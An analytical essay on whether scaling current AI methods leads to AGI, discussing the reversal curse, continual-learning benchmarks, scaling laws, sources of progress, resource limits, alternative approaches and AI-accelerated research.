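Learning a new fact from fine-tuning is a better test, and models that learn a fact in one direction can fail to recall it in the other. Berglund and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". Given the name, the model could complete the sentence, but when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, it gave the right name no more probability than a random one. Training on 30 rewordings of each fact didn't help.

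The same pattern appeared with real facts. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but named the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could identify Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but usually failed to say who her son is.

The training objective explains this fairly well. Gradient descent on "A is B" raises the probability of B after A, but does nothing to raise the probability of A after B. A model that has "A is B" in its prompt can usually answer the reverse question, because it can attend to both halves of the sentence while it answers.

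Lampinen and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini models the same material either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. The material consisted of invented facts and categories with nonsense names, so that nothing from pretraining could help. Overall, the models handled reversals and simple logical deductions better when the material was in the prompt, though fine-tuned models handled some reversals when the facts belonged to a larger, connected body of knowledge.

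Ghosh and colleagues found that models learned invented grammars better from fine-tuning, which seems to conflict with this result. But next-token training rewards a model for picking up patterns in the text, such as a grammar. It never requires the model to produce a reversed fact that follows from the text.

Lampinen and colleagues found a partial remedy. They had a model read the documents in its prompt and write out what followed from them, including reversals. They then fine-tuned the model on the documents and the inferences together. It generalized better than it did after fine-tuning on the documents alone, and in many cases better than it did with the documents in its prompt. The method requires extra computation to generate the inferences before each update.

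### Ten games of Earthborne Rangers

Researchers have begun to test whether whole systems improve with experience. In July 2026 the research institute Epoch AI introduced EBR-bench, in which an agent repeatedly plays the board game *Earthborne Rangers*. The game is obscure, consists almost entirely of text on cards, and takes an experienced person two to four hours per playthrough. Agents get the rulebook, can take notes, and know that only their last playthroughs count.

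Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes tests of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro over as many as 30 playthroughs. Their scores stayed flat, and all three remained far below an expert's 20 out of 21 objectives. One reason was fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and a random player takes 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 and didn't learn to avoid fatigue. They also kept choosing similar decks, although they were free to experiment in most of their playthroughs.

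Epoch AI then gave the agents an experienced player's advice, which added only 2 to 3.5 objectives. So the agents wrote poor notes and also got limited benefit from good ones. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

Newer models have surpassed the headline result. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one powerful card, according to *Benjamin Ou*, the Epoch AI staff page of one of the test's developers. The best human tester had used the same card. Epoch AI banned the card in September because it let players skip much of what the test was meant to measure.

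A high score doesn't show that a system learned anything during the test, so Epoch AI also calculates a learning score. This is the better of the last two results in a run of ten playthroughs, minus the better result in a run of two. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that models in July had learning scores of around zero or below. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives in one setting, and other frontier models gained two or three.

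That is real improvement in about three months, with no change to the weights during play. But the figure of five comes from one of several settings, and giving models 18 playthroughs instead of 10 added little, which suggests that they soon stop learning. Outside auditors found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with anecdotes instead of strategy. The auditors wanted agents to get regular prompts to reorganize their notes, but Epoch AI refused because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure.

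The test also shows that more context isn't always better. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when compaction happened at 250,000 tokens instead of near the limit of its context, but Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with the earlier compaction.

### Comparing experience with a fresh start

In every task, *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent's performance with its performance from a fresh start. It is a different test from Dou and colleagues' CL-bench. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database in which, for example, some prices are in cents and others in dollars. It may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and it earns more by making fewer. Halfway through, the names and formats of the tables change, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. The other five tasks include playing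 poker against an opponent with fixed weaknesses and forecasting furniture sales.

If a system averages *r* with its memory, *r*₀ when it starts each problem afresh, and the maximum is *r*ₘ, then

gain = (*r* − *r*₀)/(*r*ₘ − *r*₀)

A gain of 100% would mean that experience had closed the whole gap to a perfect score.

| Memory | Model | Gain (%) | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | $30 |
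| Claude Code (record, summarized when long) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | $39 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | $32 |
| Mem0 (automatic notes and retrieval) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | $18 |
| Full record in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | $18 |
| ACE (a playbook updated after each problem) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | $63 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | $14 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full record works better than dedicated memory systems. The table supports this for notepads and ACE, but Mem0 matched the full record when both used the same model. The sequences are also short, from 12 to 120 problems, which favours keeping everything. Memory systems should matter more once the record no longer fits in the model's context.

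All the systems learned something, but even the best closed only a quarter of the gap. They were slow to revise early conclusions that turned out to be wrong. On a set of clinical studies with misleading correlations, they learned almost nothing, though human experts had judged the pattern learnable. In late November 2026, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* still listed only the 12 systems from the launch, so it can't show whether newer models have improved as they did on EBR-bench.

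The apparent benefit of experience depends on how researchers choose the tasks. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez et al., 2026) compared ordinary sequences of tasks with sequences in which later tasks deliberately reuse parts of earlier ones. The difference between good and bad memory designs was much clearer on the second kind. On ordinary sequences and unrelated tasks, the gains were often small, and stored memories sometimes made agents worse. *ContinualSkillBench* found that working through related tasks in order generally helped, but the size of the benefit varied widely across models and subjects.

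For more recent agents, keeping a history seems to save time more than it improves the final result. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared five agents with and without their history on sequences of machine learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each problem. A quarter of the way through the allotted time, the agents with a history led by an average of 24 points out of 100. By the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol finished slightly worse with their history than without it.

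A faster start may account for much of the early lead. The efficiency measure counts an agent's score as zero until it submits a valid solution, and Kimi K3 submitted one 9.2 minutes sooner when it had its history. If that first solution scored 70 points, the head start alone would add 21 points, nearly all of Kimi's 21.3-point gain on this measure. Much of the gain could therefore come from knowing how to submit a file, which is useful experience but not much of an insight into machine learning.

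*Continual Learning Exam* uses tasks that are closer to a job. It has 120 of them from 89 professional roles, each with five assignments, and an agent must pass one assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the tasks. *Continual Learning Exam* treats this as a sign of how hard it is to learn from experience. But a system that learned nothing and had a 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would pass 46% of them all and finish 24% of the tasks. Without a comparison with agents that start each assignment fresh, we can't tell from these scores whether the agents learned poorly or failed for other reasons.

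Within a single long job, agents do keep improving for a while. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance, tracked five models on 134 tasks for 12 hours and fitted their average scores with

*S*(*t*) = *S*ₘ/(1 + (*t*ₕ/*t*)ᵇ)

where *S*ₘ is the ceiling, *t*ₕ the time needed to get halfway there, and *b* the steepness. For Claude Opus 4.8 the ceiling is 0.55 and the halfway point 0.8 hours. By this formula it reaches 0.51 after 12 hours, and another 12 hours would add about 0.02. Liu and colleagues saw agents level off in much the same way on problems where the best people kept improving for days.

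### Whether learning has to reach the weights

Optimists about current methods think contexts and notes will be enough. Patel, who disagrees, summarizes their argument that if new employees take six months to become useful, a model could keep six months of experience in its context. Transformer quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, as expecting scaling to produce "something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". Amodei has said there is some evidence that continual learning is less difficult than it seems.

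Patel first questions how models would acquire such an ability. Developers hope that RLVR on millions of tasks will make models good at learning anything within a session. But RLVR needs tasks that a model can replay as well as answers that a program can check. For a coding task, developers can start a thousand identical copies of the same software project and run an agent in each. They can't send a thousand agents through the same checkout on Amazon's website, so they first have to build imitations of such sites. Patel thinks this is one reason models have improved more slowly at operating computers than at coding.

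Nobody can copy the world and rerun a startup or an election with one decision changed, and each result takes months or years to arrive. Luck also makes it harder to tell which decisions helped. By ordinary statistical standards, a lawyer would need to try about 1,600 cases with each approach to tell a 55% chance of winning from a 50% chance.

People can't run 1,600 trials of each approach either. They learn to argue cases from explanations, other people's experience and small signs during a trial that something is going badly, and a model can in principle use all of these in its prompt. So Patel's argument is strong against training directly on such jobs with RLVR, but weaker against the hope that a model can learn how to learn on replayable tasks and then apply that skill to a real task that nobody can replay. Patel calls that an open empirical question. The ARC-AGI-3 results are encouraging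 for games that last minutes, but the evidence from longer tasks is much less encouraging.

His other objection is that even excellent learning in the prompt would be wasted. He estimates that a laboratory uses 30 to 50% of its computation to serve users, and this is when a model works in real organizations and makes its real mistakes. He doesn't think a store of keys and values can keep growing to hold everything learned this way. He also thinks that people generalize partly because they compress what they learn, while a model with a perfect record of its prompt doesn't need to.

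Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agrees with Patel that the missing ability is a major obstacle. He argued on Patel's podcast that people start out without the knowledge their jobs require and get it through continual learning. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed go further with their "big world hypothesis". As Sequoia Capital summarizes it, the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so every agent works with approximations that it must keep updating. On that view, a system would have to keep learning no matter how much it was trained in advance.

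The hypothesis is plausible, but it doesn't settle where updates should be stored, because a note that corrects an outdated fact is also an update. The case for updating the weights is stronger for skills that are hard to write down. Reading a page of advice doesn't teach anyone to drive, and the strategy guide for *Earthborne Rangers* at first did little to help agents that played each turn badly.

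Updating the weights with current methods wouldn't be enough either. A model fine-tuned on its experience might remember a fact in only one direction, such as "A is B" but not "B is A", and might lose older skills. If all users shared the updated model, one user's secrets could leak to another, and hostile users could teach it bad behaviour. Giving each customer separate weights would avoid this sharing, but each model would learn from much less experience.

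Developers can already train models on experience in batches. The company Cursor said in 2025 that it retrained its code-completion model every few hours on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. This works because the model handles over 400 million requests a day, so the developers can average over huge numbers of them. An employee, by contrast, can usually learn from a single expensive mistake.

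## Whether these effects add up to a route to AGI

Current models can work out an unfamiliar game in minutes, but they keep little of what they learn and soon stop improving with experience. Anyone who expects scaling to produce AGI therefore needs a reason to think that further scaling will overcome these limits. Gwern Branwen's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written after the release of GPT-3, is the best-known attempt to give one.

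### The scaling hypothesis

Branwen distinguishes a strong version of the scaling hypothesis from a weak one. In the strong version, researchers only need an architecture, such as the transformer, that works on many kinds of data. As they train larger networks, more sophisticated behaviour emerges because it is the easiest way to do well on such varied data. In the weak version, which he attributes to DeepMind, researchers still have to find the right algorithms one by one, and scale then makes each one more powerful.

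The strong version of the argument depends on the idea that predicting text well enough requires intelligence. Branwen tracks a model's loss in bits per character. Guessing at random among 256 possible bytes gives a loss of 8 bits. Learning how common each letter is lowers this to about 5, and learning words and spelling lowers it to 3 or 4. At 1 to 2 bits, the output sounds human for a few sentences, while people score about 0.7 bits.

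By this stage, serious mistakes barely affect the loss. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a model that picks "he" or "she" with equal probability loses one bit on the pronoun, or 0.014 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters. Branwen infers that the last few tenths of a bit contain most of what we would call understanding, such as keeping track of who is alive in a story.

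He also argues that networks generalize only when they can't memorize. In the video game CoinRun, programs trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels and got worse at others, while programs trained on thousands began to solve levels they had never seen.

Before GPT-3, Branwen found this argument logically sound but unconvincing, because scaling might have required more text than exists or impossibly large models. GPT-3 changed his mind because it improved so much at an affordable scale. He calculated that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, and that a thousand times more computation would lower it to 1.24. But 3.3 is in bits and 1.73 is in nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the drop was only 25%, on somewhat different text. The correction strengthens his argument, because the predicted drop of 28% would be at least as large as the one that impressed him.

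### Abilities that sceptics doubted

*How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, a sceptical essay from the years after GPT-3, argued that transformers mostly interpolate between examples they have seen, and so would struggle to find rules that hold outside the training data. Galileo found such a rule when he noticed that a pendulum's period depends on its length and not its weight. GPT-3 had scored only 35% on multiple-choice questions about conceptual physics, where guessing would score 25%, and had answered that a horse has four eyes. The essay predicted that a completely different architecture would soon overtake transformers.

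That hasn't happened, and mathematics has become one of the models' best subjects. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original problems whose answers a program can check, and its hardest level, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and later solved the one problem that no AI had solved. The two scores are for different sets, because Epoch AI had meanwhile corrected many faulty problems and reduced the tier to 43, but these corrections can't explain most of the increase.

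The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives a broader view by combining many benchmarks on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method. In a simplified form, the expected score of a model with capability *C* on a benchmark of difficulty *D* is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

where *s* is how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. Fitting this to many results at once makes it possible to compare models that took different tests, and to continue the scale after the older tests become too easy. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 166, and led in mathematics but not in software engineering.

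No score on this index corresponds to AGI. The index summarizes performance on its benchmarks, so a model's score could keep rising while the model remained poor at something they don't measure. The record is strong evidence against claims that a particular test is out of reach for transformers, but it is weaker evidence about abilities for which nobody has a good test.

### Whether the missing abilities will follow

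The abilities that models still lack may not arrive in the same way as those gained since 2020. For most of these newer abilities, developers had plenty of examples or answers that a program could check. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that models will be able to learn a job over several months.

Some AI researchers take this possibility seriously even though they expect rapid progress. In Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra imagines systems that become extremely good at whatever people put into a benchmark or training environment, but fall short elsewhere because of a persistent gap between simulation and reality. He thinks this is unlikely, because reinforcement learning already generalizes to some extent. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, describes a cycle in which each new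 model amazes people, then starts to feel dumb after a month or so. Each model catches up with people in some areas, but he can't say how many more cycles it will take.

A supporter of scaling can reply that the way models are trained, as well as past results, gives a reason to expect abilities that nobody has yet observed, including some that are hard to test. If an ability helps to predict text, a model without it will make avoidable errors, so training will keep favouring any change that supplies it.

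The reply doesn't cover every ability, though. Pretraining scores a model on how well it predicts each part of a document from the parts before it, not on whether it would retain what a user taught it in an earlier session. Loss could therefore reach its minimum without producing lasting memory. Developers can reward such memory directly, such as by training on long sequences of related tasks, but then the improvement would come from a new training objective and not just from size.

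### Whether lower loss makes models smarter fast enough

The blogger nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, divided the enthusiasts' argument into four claims:

1. Developers can keep lowering loss by adding computation and data.
2. They might be able to lower it all the way to the floor set by the randomness of text.
3. A model that understood every pattern in text would have a large share of all human abilities. It could write a textbook on advanced geometry or imitate a debate between leading economists.
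4. Each feasible increase in scale makes models noticeably smarter.

He accepted the first three but doubted the fourth. The missing intelligence might require ten times more computation or 10¹⁰⁰ times more. It might even depend on a reduction in loss too small to measure. So a model at the end of the curve could be intelligent in theory but require more computation than anyone could obtain.

In nostalgebraist's view, the only evidence for the fourth claim was that GPT-3 seemed smarter than GPT-2. He thought prompting was a poor way to test this, because it also measures how well a model infers which task the user wants. On most tasks, GPT-3 with examples in its prompt did about as well as BERT-Large, a fine-tuned model 500 times smaller. OpenAI researchers had concluded that small models identify every American president as George Washington. But when nostalgebraist gave small GPT-2 models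 the start of a list of presidents, the right name was often among their ten most likely continuations. He expected larger models to be useful and "banal", without any kind of intelligence that GPT-2 lacked.

A commenter called janus agreed about the tests. In one experiment, GPT-3 sorted lists of five numbers correctly 28% of the time when the prompt described the task in ordinary English, 50% after ten examples, and 76% when the prompt was written like Python documentation, with no examples. But janus defended the fourth claim, arguing that reliability compounds, so an improvement that nostalgebraist could hardly notice in a paragraph might still determine whether a model can finish a long task.

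The mathematics results are hard to reconcile with the prediction of banality, and nostalgebraist had stopped fully endorsing some of his claims by the time he published the draft. His question about speed is still a good one. In Branwen's formula, loss is proportional to computation raised to the power −0.048, so repeating the 25% drop from GPT-2 to GPT-3 takes 400 times as much computation. That would take a little under four years if computation grows fivefold a year. The formula doesn't predict whether the next such drop will bring as much new ability as the last one. The models that solved FrontierMath don't settle this either, because they had a great deal of training beyond pure prediction.

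### Dividing progress among size, data and methods

Recent gains are weaker evidence for scaling than they look if most of them came from sources other than size. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates how much of a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, came from training computation, release date and developer. It covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

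Each tenfold increase in computation raised the log-odds of a right answer by 0.79. Computation for the best models grew about 5,000-fold, which adds 2.9 to the log-odds. Improvements shared by all developers had the same effect as 7.5 times as much computation, which adds 0.7. For a model that starts at 10%, the extra computation would raise the score to 67%, and the shared improvements alone to 18%. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to computation. Methods mattered more for small models, as the computation major developers needed to reach a fairly low score fell 50-fold.

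The study is good evidence that size drove progress up to early 2025, at least on exam questions. But the best model in its final period was GPT-4.5, which doesn't reason at length before it answers, so the study can't show how much RLVR contributed to later gains.

The effect of better methods is also hard to separate from the effect of size. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites three estimates that the computation needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that changing the assumptions behind such estimates can shift some of them by nearly a factor of ten. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains it extrapolates for 2017 to 2023: the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, and the Chinchilla rule for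 dividing computation between parameters and data. Both save more at larger scales, so developers would have gained much less from them if they had kept their models small.

Much of the rest may be better data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argued this from experience, without detailed evidence. Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that combined model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data made training 12 times more efficient, and newer designs 3.7 times. But the experiment's largest runs used about 30,000 times less computation than GPT-3, and careful data selection probably matters most for small models, which have little capacity to spare for low-quality data. The experimenters also think the new designs mattered mainly because they made enormous training runs possible, which small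 runs can't show.

Toby Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* separates the effect of training from the effect of longer reasoning by comparing a base model with its reasoning successor on hard mathematics problems. With answers of the same length, reinforcement learning added 6 percentage points. Reasoning for up to 30 times as long added another 28, or 82% of the total gain. On two other benchmarks, longer reasoning accounted for 63% and 92% of the gain. Ord thinks this is a worse kind of progress, because users pay for the longer reasoning every time.

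Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* replies that the cost of using a model should be compared with the cost of having a person do the same task. Suppose running a model costs $5 on a task that a person would do for $100, and running its successor costs $50 on a task that a person would do for $1,000. The successor uses ten times as much computation, but both models cost 5% as much as a person. Developers can also train the next model on the best results of long reasoning, so that it needs less reasoning to reach the same answer. Ord's comparison doesn't address how much this lowers the cost, which is an empirical question.

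No study in this group measures the contribution of paid experts. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations.

Almost all of these gains are prosaic in Christiano's sense, since they required engineering but no new theory of intelligence. They support the wider claim about known methods more than the claim about emergence and quick learning, because learning a skill from purchased examples doesn't show that a model can learn skills for which its developer bought none.

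### Data, money and power

Even if scaling would eventually produce AGI, developers may run out of training data first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training datasets have grown 2.5-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues (2024) estimated that the public internet holds about 300 trillion tokens of usable text. If datasets kept growing at the same rate, a developer who starts from the 36 trillion tokens used for Qwen 3 would reach that limit in a little over two years. A method that made training ten times more data-efficient would delay this by two and a half years.

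Money also runs out, though more slowly. According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. At those rates, the 400-fold increase in computation needed to reduce loss by another 25% would multiply the cost by about 100. If the largest run now costs $1 billion, that larger run would cost $100 billion, which the biggest companies could perhaps afford. A second 25% drop would cost more than $10 trillion. These figures assume the GPT-3-era formula, and better methods would lower them.

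Chip supply is another constraint. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power used in the largest training runs grows fivefold. If both trends continued, the share of the world's AI computing that goes into the largest run would double every year. A run that uses 3% now would need all of it in about five years. Power is a less immediate obstacle. The largest data centres already approach a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, and Epoch AI finds that companies can build one that size in about two years. It expects the main trends to last until 2030.

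The growth may already be less steady than the long-run average suggests. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) claimed that pretraining growth had stalled and that reinforcement learning was too inefficient to replace it. However, the ECI rose faster after 2024 than before. AI agents have also become more efficient to run. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

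Resource limits are a serious objection to reaching AGI through ever-larger pretraining runs, but a weaker objection to prosaic AI. Mertens and colleagues expect that if growth in computation slows, progress at the frontier may slow significantly, because it would then depend on better methods. This slowdown would delay AGI, but it would rule out the scaling route only if the methods also stopped improving.

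### Other routes

Scaling could also be a strong route to AGI if the other routes are weaker. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes several researchers who have left large AI companies to pursue alternatives.

Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs after leaving Meta, wants systems that learn a model of the world by watching and acting. His design, called JEPA, doesn't try to predict every pixel of a video. It turns each frame into a compact description and predicts the next description. In a simplified form, training reduces

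error = (*P*(*E*(*x*), *a*) − *E*(*y*))²

where *x* is the current frame, *y* the next one, *a* the action in between, *E* the network that produces descriptions and *P* the network that predicts. A system can then ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of individual leaves. It could also cheat by giving every frame the same description, so developers need extra measures to prevent that.

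Assran and colleagues (2025) trained one such system, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could direct a robot arm to pick up and move objects it hadn't seen before. That is an impressively small amount of robot data, but V-JEPA 2 can do a much narrower range of tasks than language models can. It consists of transformers trained by gradient descent, so by a broad definition it is prosaic AI too.

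Rich Sutton's alternative is an agent that never stops learning from its own experience. With Andrew Barto, he developed temporal-difference learning, in which an agent corrects each prediction by comparing it with the next one:

*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + α(*r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*))

*V*(*s*) is the agent's estimate of how well things will go from situation *s*, *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the next situation, γ discounts the future, and α is the size of the correction. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 50%, makes a move, and then estimates it at 70%. With α at 0.1 and no discounting, it raises the earlier estimate to 52% without waiting for the game to end. In the 1990s, a backgammon program using this idea played nearly as well as the best humans. The idea also fits how the brain's dopamine system behaves. Elsayed, Vasan and Mahmood (2024) showed that deep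 networks can learn Atari games and simulated robot control from a stream of experience without storing any of it. No such agent has yet learned anything like the range of skills a language model has.

Steven Byrnes's main evidence for brain-like AGI is the human brain, which proves that some physical system can learn efficiently throughout life. He has no AI system that demonstrates the approach, and the brain's existence doesn't show how soon anyone will work out its algorithm.

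Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit rules. In AlphaGeometry (2024), a language model proposed extra lines and points for a diagram, and a logic program derived what followed. The system solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, while the best earlier program had solved 10. Later that year, its successor and a related system earned a silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2025, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores by reasoning in ordinary language. The boundary between neurosymbolic systems and language models is again unclear, because a language model that writes and runs a program also combines a network with explicit rules.

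Scaled language models are far ahead of other approaches in demonstrated results. But developers have spent vastly more on them, and poor early results are weak evidence against a method that needs scale. Neural networks also looked like a dead end for decades. The comparison therefore supports scaling more strongly for the next few years than for the long run.

### AI that improves AI research

A model that learns inefficiently might still help find a more efficient way to learn. In Forethought's detailed version of this argument, scaling first produces systems that match people at AI research. These systems then do research inside data centres until they find an algorithm that needs as little data as a person does, and that algorithm learns the other jobs in the economy.

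The argument rests on the difference between a trained network and the algorithm that trains it. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm could learn either game. Researchers invented the transformer for text, and it also worked for images and sound. An algorithm developed on digital tasks might therefore work well on jobs it was never tested on. It would still need data, but not much. If 1,000 people recorded their work for four months, they would produce more than 300 years of experience.

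On this route, AGI itself might not be prosaic, because the final algorithm could be a new idea found by automated researchers that scaling had produced. In that case, the current approach would still have led to AGI, but the critics would be right that current learning methods are inadequate.

The best public figures on the first step come from the companies themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026 on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya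 completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026).

The ideas behind new AI models still come mostly from people. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea they identified behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one said his main idea started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later stages of training still credited people with every idea they named.

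Some outside evidence suggests that this help matters. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, with access to confidential research and to data on unreleased models. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it called that figure uncertain. If that figure is right, the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old one. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the key stages of training entirely by itself.

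A direct test of invention was less encouraging. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to find a training method as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. In the published method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of its gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This is an early result with a single target, which was demanding because the researchers chose an idea that had already succeeded.

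Partial automation can also have surprisingly little effect on the overall pace. If agents do a share *f* of the work *s* times faster and people do the rest at the old speed,

speed-up = 1/(1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

Schulman thinks that a model which writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher 100 times more productive, because if 80% of the work is done 100 times faster, research as a whole goes less than five times faster. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) says that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that the future pace is uncertain. Wen's survey of the field, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), found that some systems can improve how they produce later improvements in limited settings, but that no study has established reliably accelerating self-improvement.

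Forethought concedes that a lack of data may significantly delay the automation of AI research. Models can learn from millions of examples of code, but there are few examples of good judgment about what to investigate. Forethought also expects a temporary handicap whenever AI invents a new technique. Current models learned about the transformer from countless tutorials and programs, but none would exist yet for a new technique.

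A shortage of computation could be a bigger obstacle. Forethought's forecasts depend on a number *r*, roughly how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles for each doubling of total research effort. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. But if half of past software progress depended on ever-larger training runs, *r* would halve once computation stopped growing, from 1.5 to 0.75, for example. Forethought considers it very plausible that this could prevent an acceleration. The concern is more serious because two scale-dependent changes were found to account for 88% of earlier gains, although METR's results suggest that at least one company has recently sped up without needing faster growth in computation.

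## Evidence that would confirm or refute the claim

Both sides of the debate about scaling can explain most of what has happened so far. When GPT-6 Astra did well at unfamiliar games, for example, supporters credited fast learning, while critics could reply that the model might have practised on similar games. An observation tests the claim only if supporters and critics expected different results beforehand.

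Bayes' rule makes this precise:

new odds = old odds × P(result if the claim is true)/P(result if the claim is false)

The likelihood ratio is the probability that supporters gave a result divided by the probability that critics gave it. In a hypothetical case, an observer starts with even odds on whether scaling leads to AGI, and a larger model then writes good limericks. Supporters gave this a 90% chance. Critics gave it 80%, because the training data contains plenty of limericks. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so the observer's probability rises only from 50% to 53%. A more informative test would be whether a model can learn an invented trade in a week and still practise it a month later. If supporters gave this a 60% chance and critics 10%, the ratio for success would be 6, and the observer's probability would rise from 50% to 86%. If the model failed, it would drop to 31%.

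People need to write these percentages down beforehand. Critics who would have given the limericks a 30% chance may find them unsurprising after reading a few, and then say 80%. The observer should have used the critics' original 30% and moved to 75%.

Some views are very hard to test this way. In the comments under his 2021 post, nostalgebraist guessed that transformers mostly imitate reasoning by drawing on compressed memories of their training text. He expected the imitation to keep improving and the weakness beneath it to stay invisible for a long time. Until the weakness shows, he and the supporters of scaling expect similar scores. janus, who disagreed with him, suggested that they find specific claims about future systems, including their internal workings, on which the two views would differ.

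The two sides also have to agree on what they are testing. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, one participant said the sceptics' claim in 2022 was that scaling up training data alone would not solve hallucinations and reasoning. Another pointed to questions that GPT-2 failed and newer models answer perfectly well. Both could be right, because the newer models differ from GPT-2 in how they were trained as well as in size.

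### Forecasts that have come due

nostalgebraist's post contains several predictions that one can now grade, at least roughly.

| Prediction in 2021 | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger language models will be highly impactful | Right |
| They will probably automate all the routine language tasks one could almost imagine GPT-3 doing | Too vague to grade, though models now do much of this work |
| They will be weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other abilities, and little will come of it | Wrong in mathematics, now one of their best subjects |
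| Scaling will hardly ever "flip a switch" | Mixed: the metric explains many jumps but not all |
| GPT-4 will lose track of a story less often than GPT-3, but just as badly | Right about how often; nobody has measured how badly |

He began revising these views within months. In November 2021 he added that BIG-Bench's organizers had shown preliminary results for four tasks, two of which improved suddenly at about 100 billion parameters.

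His mistake about reasoning is the most informative, because janus and other enthusiasts expected the opposite. But the models that now solve research problems were not trained on prediction alone, so the result supports prosaic AI in the broad sense more than it supports size.

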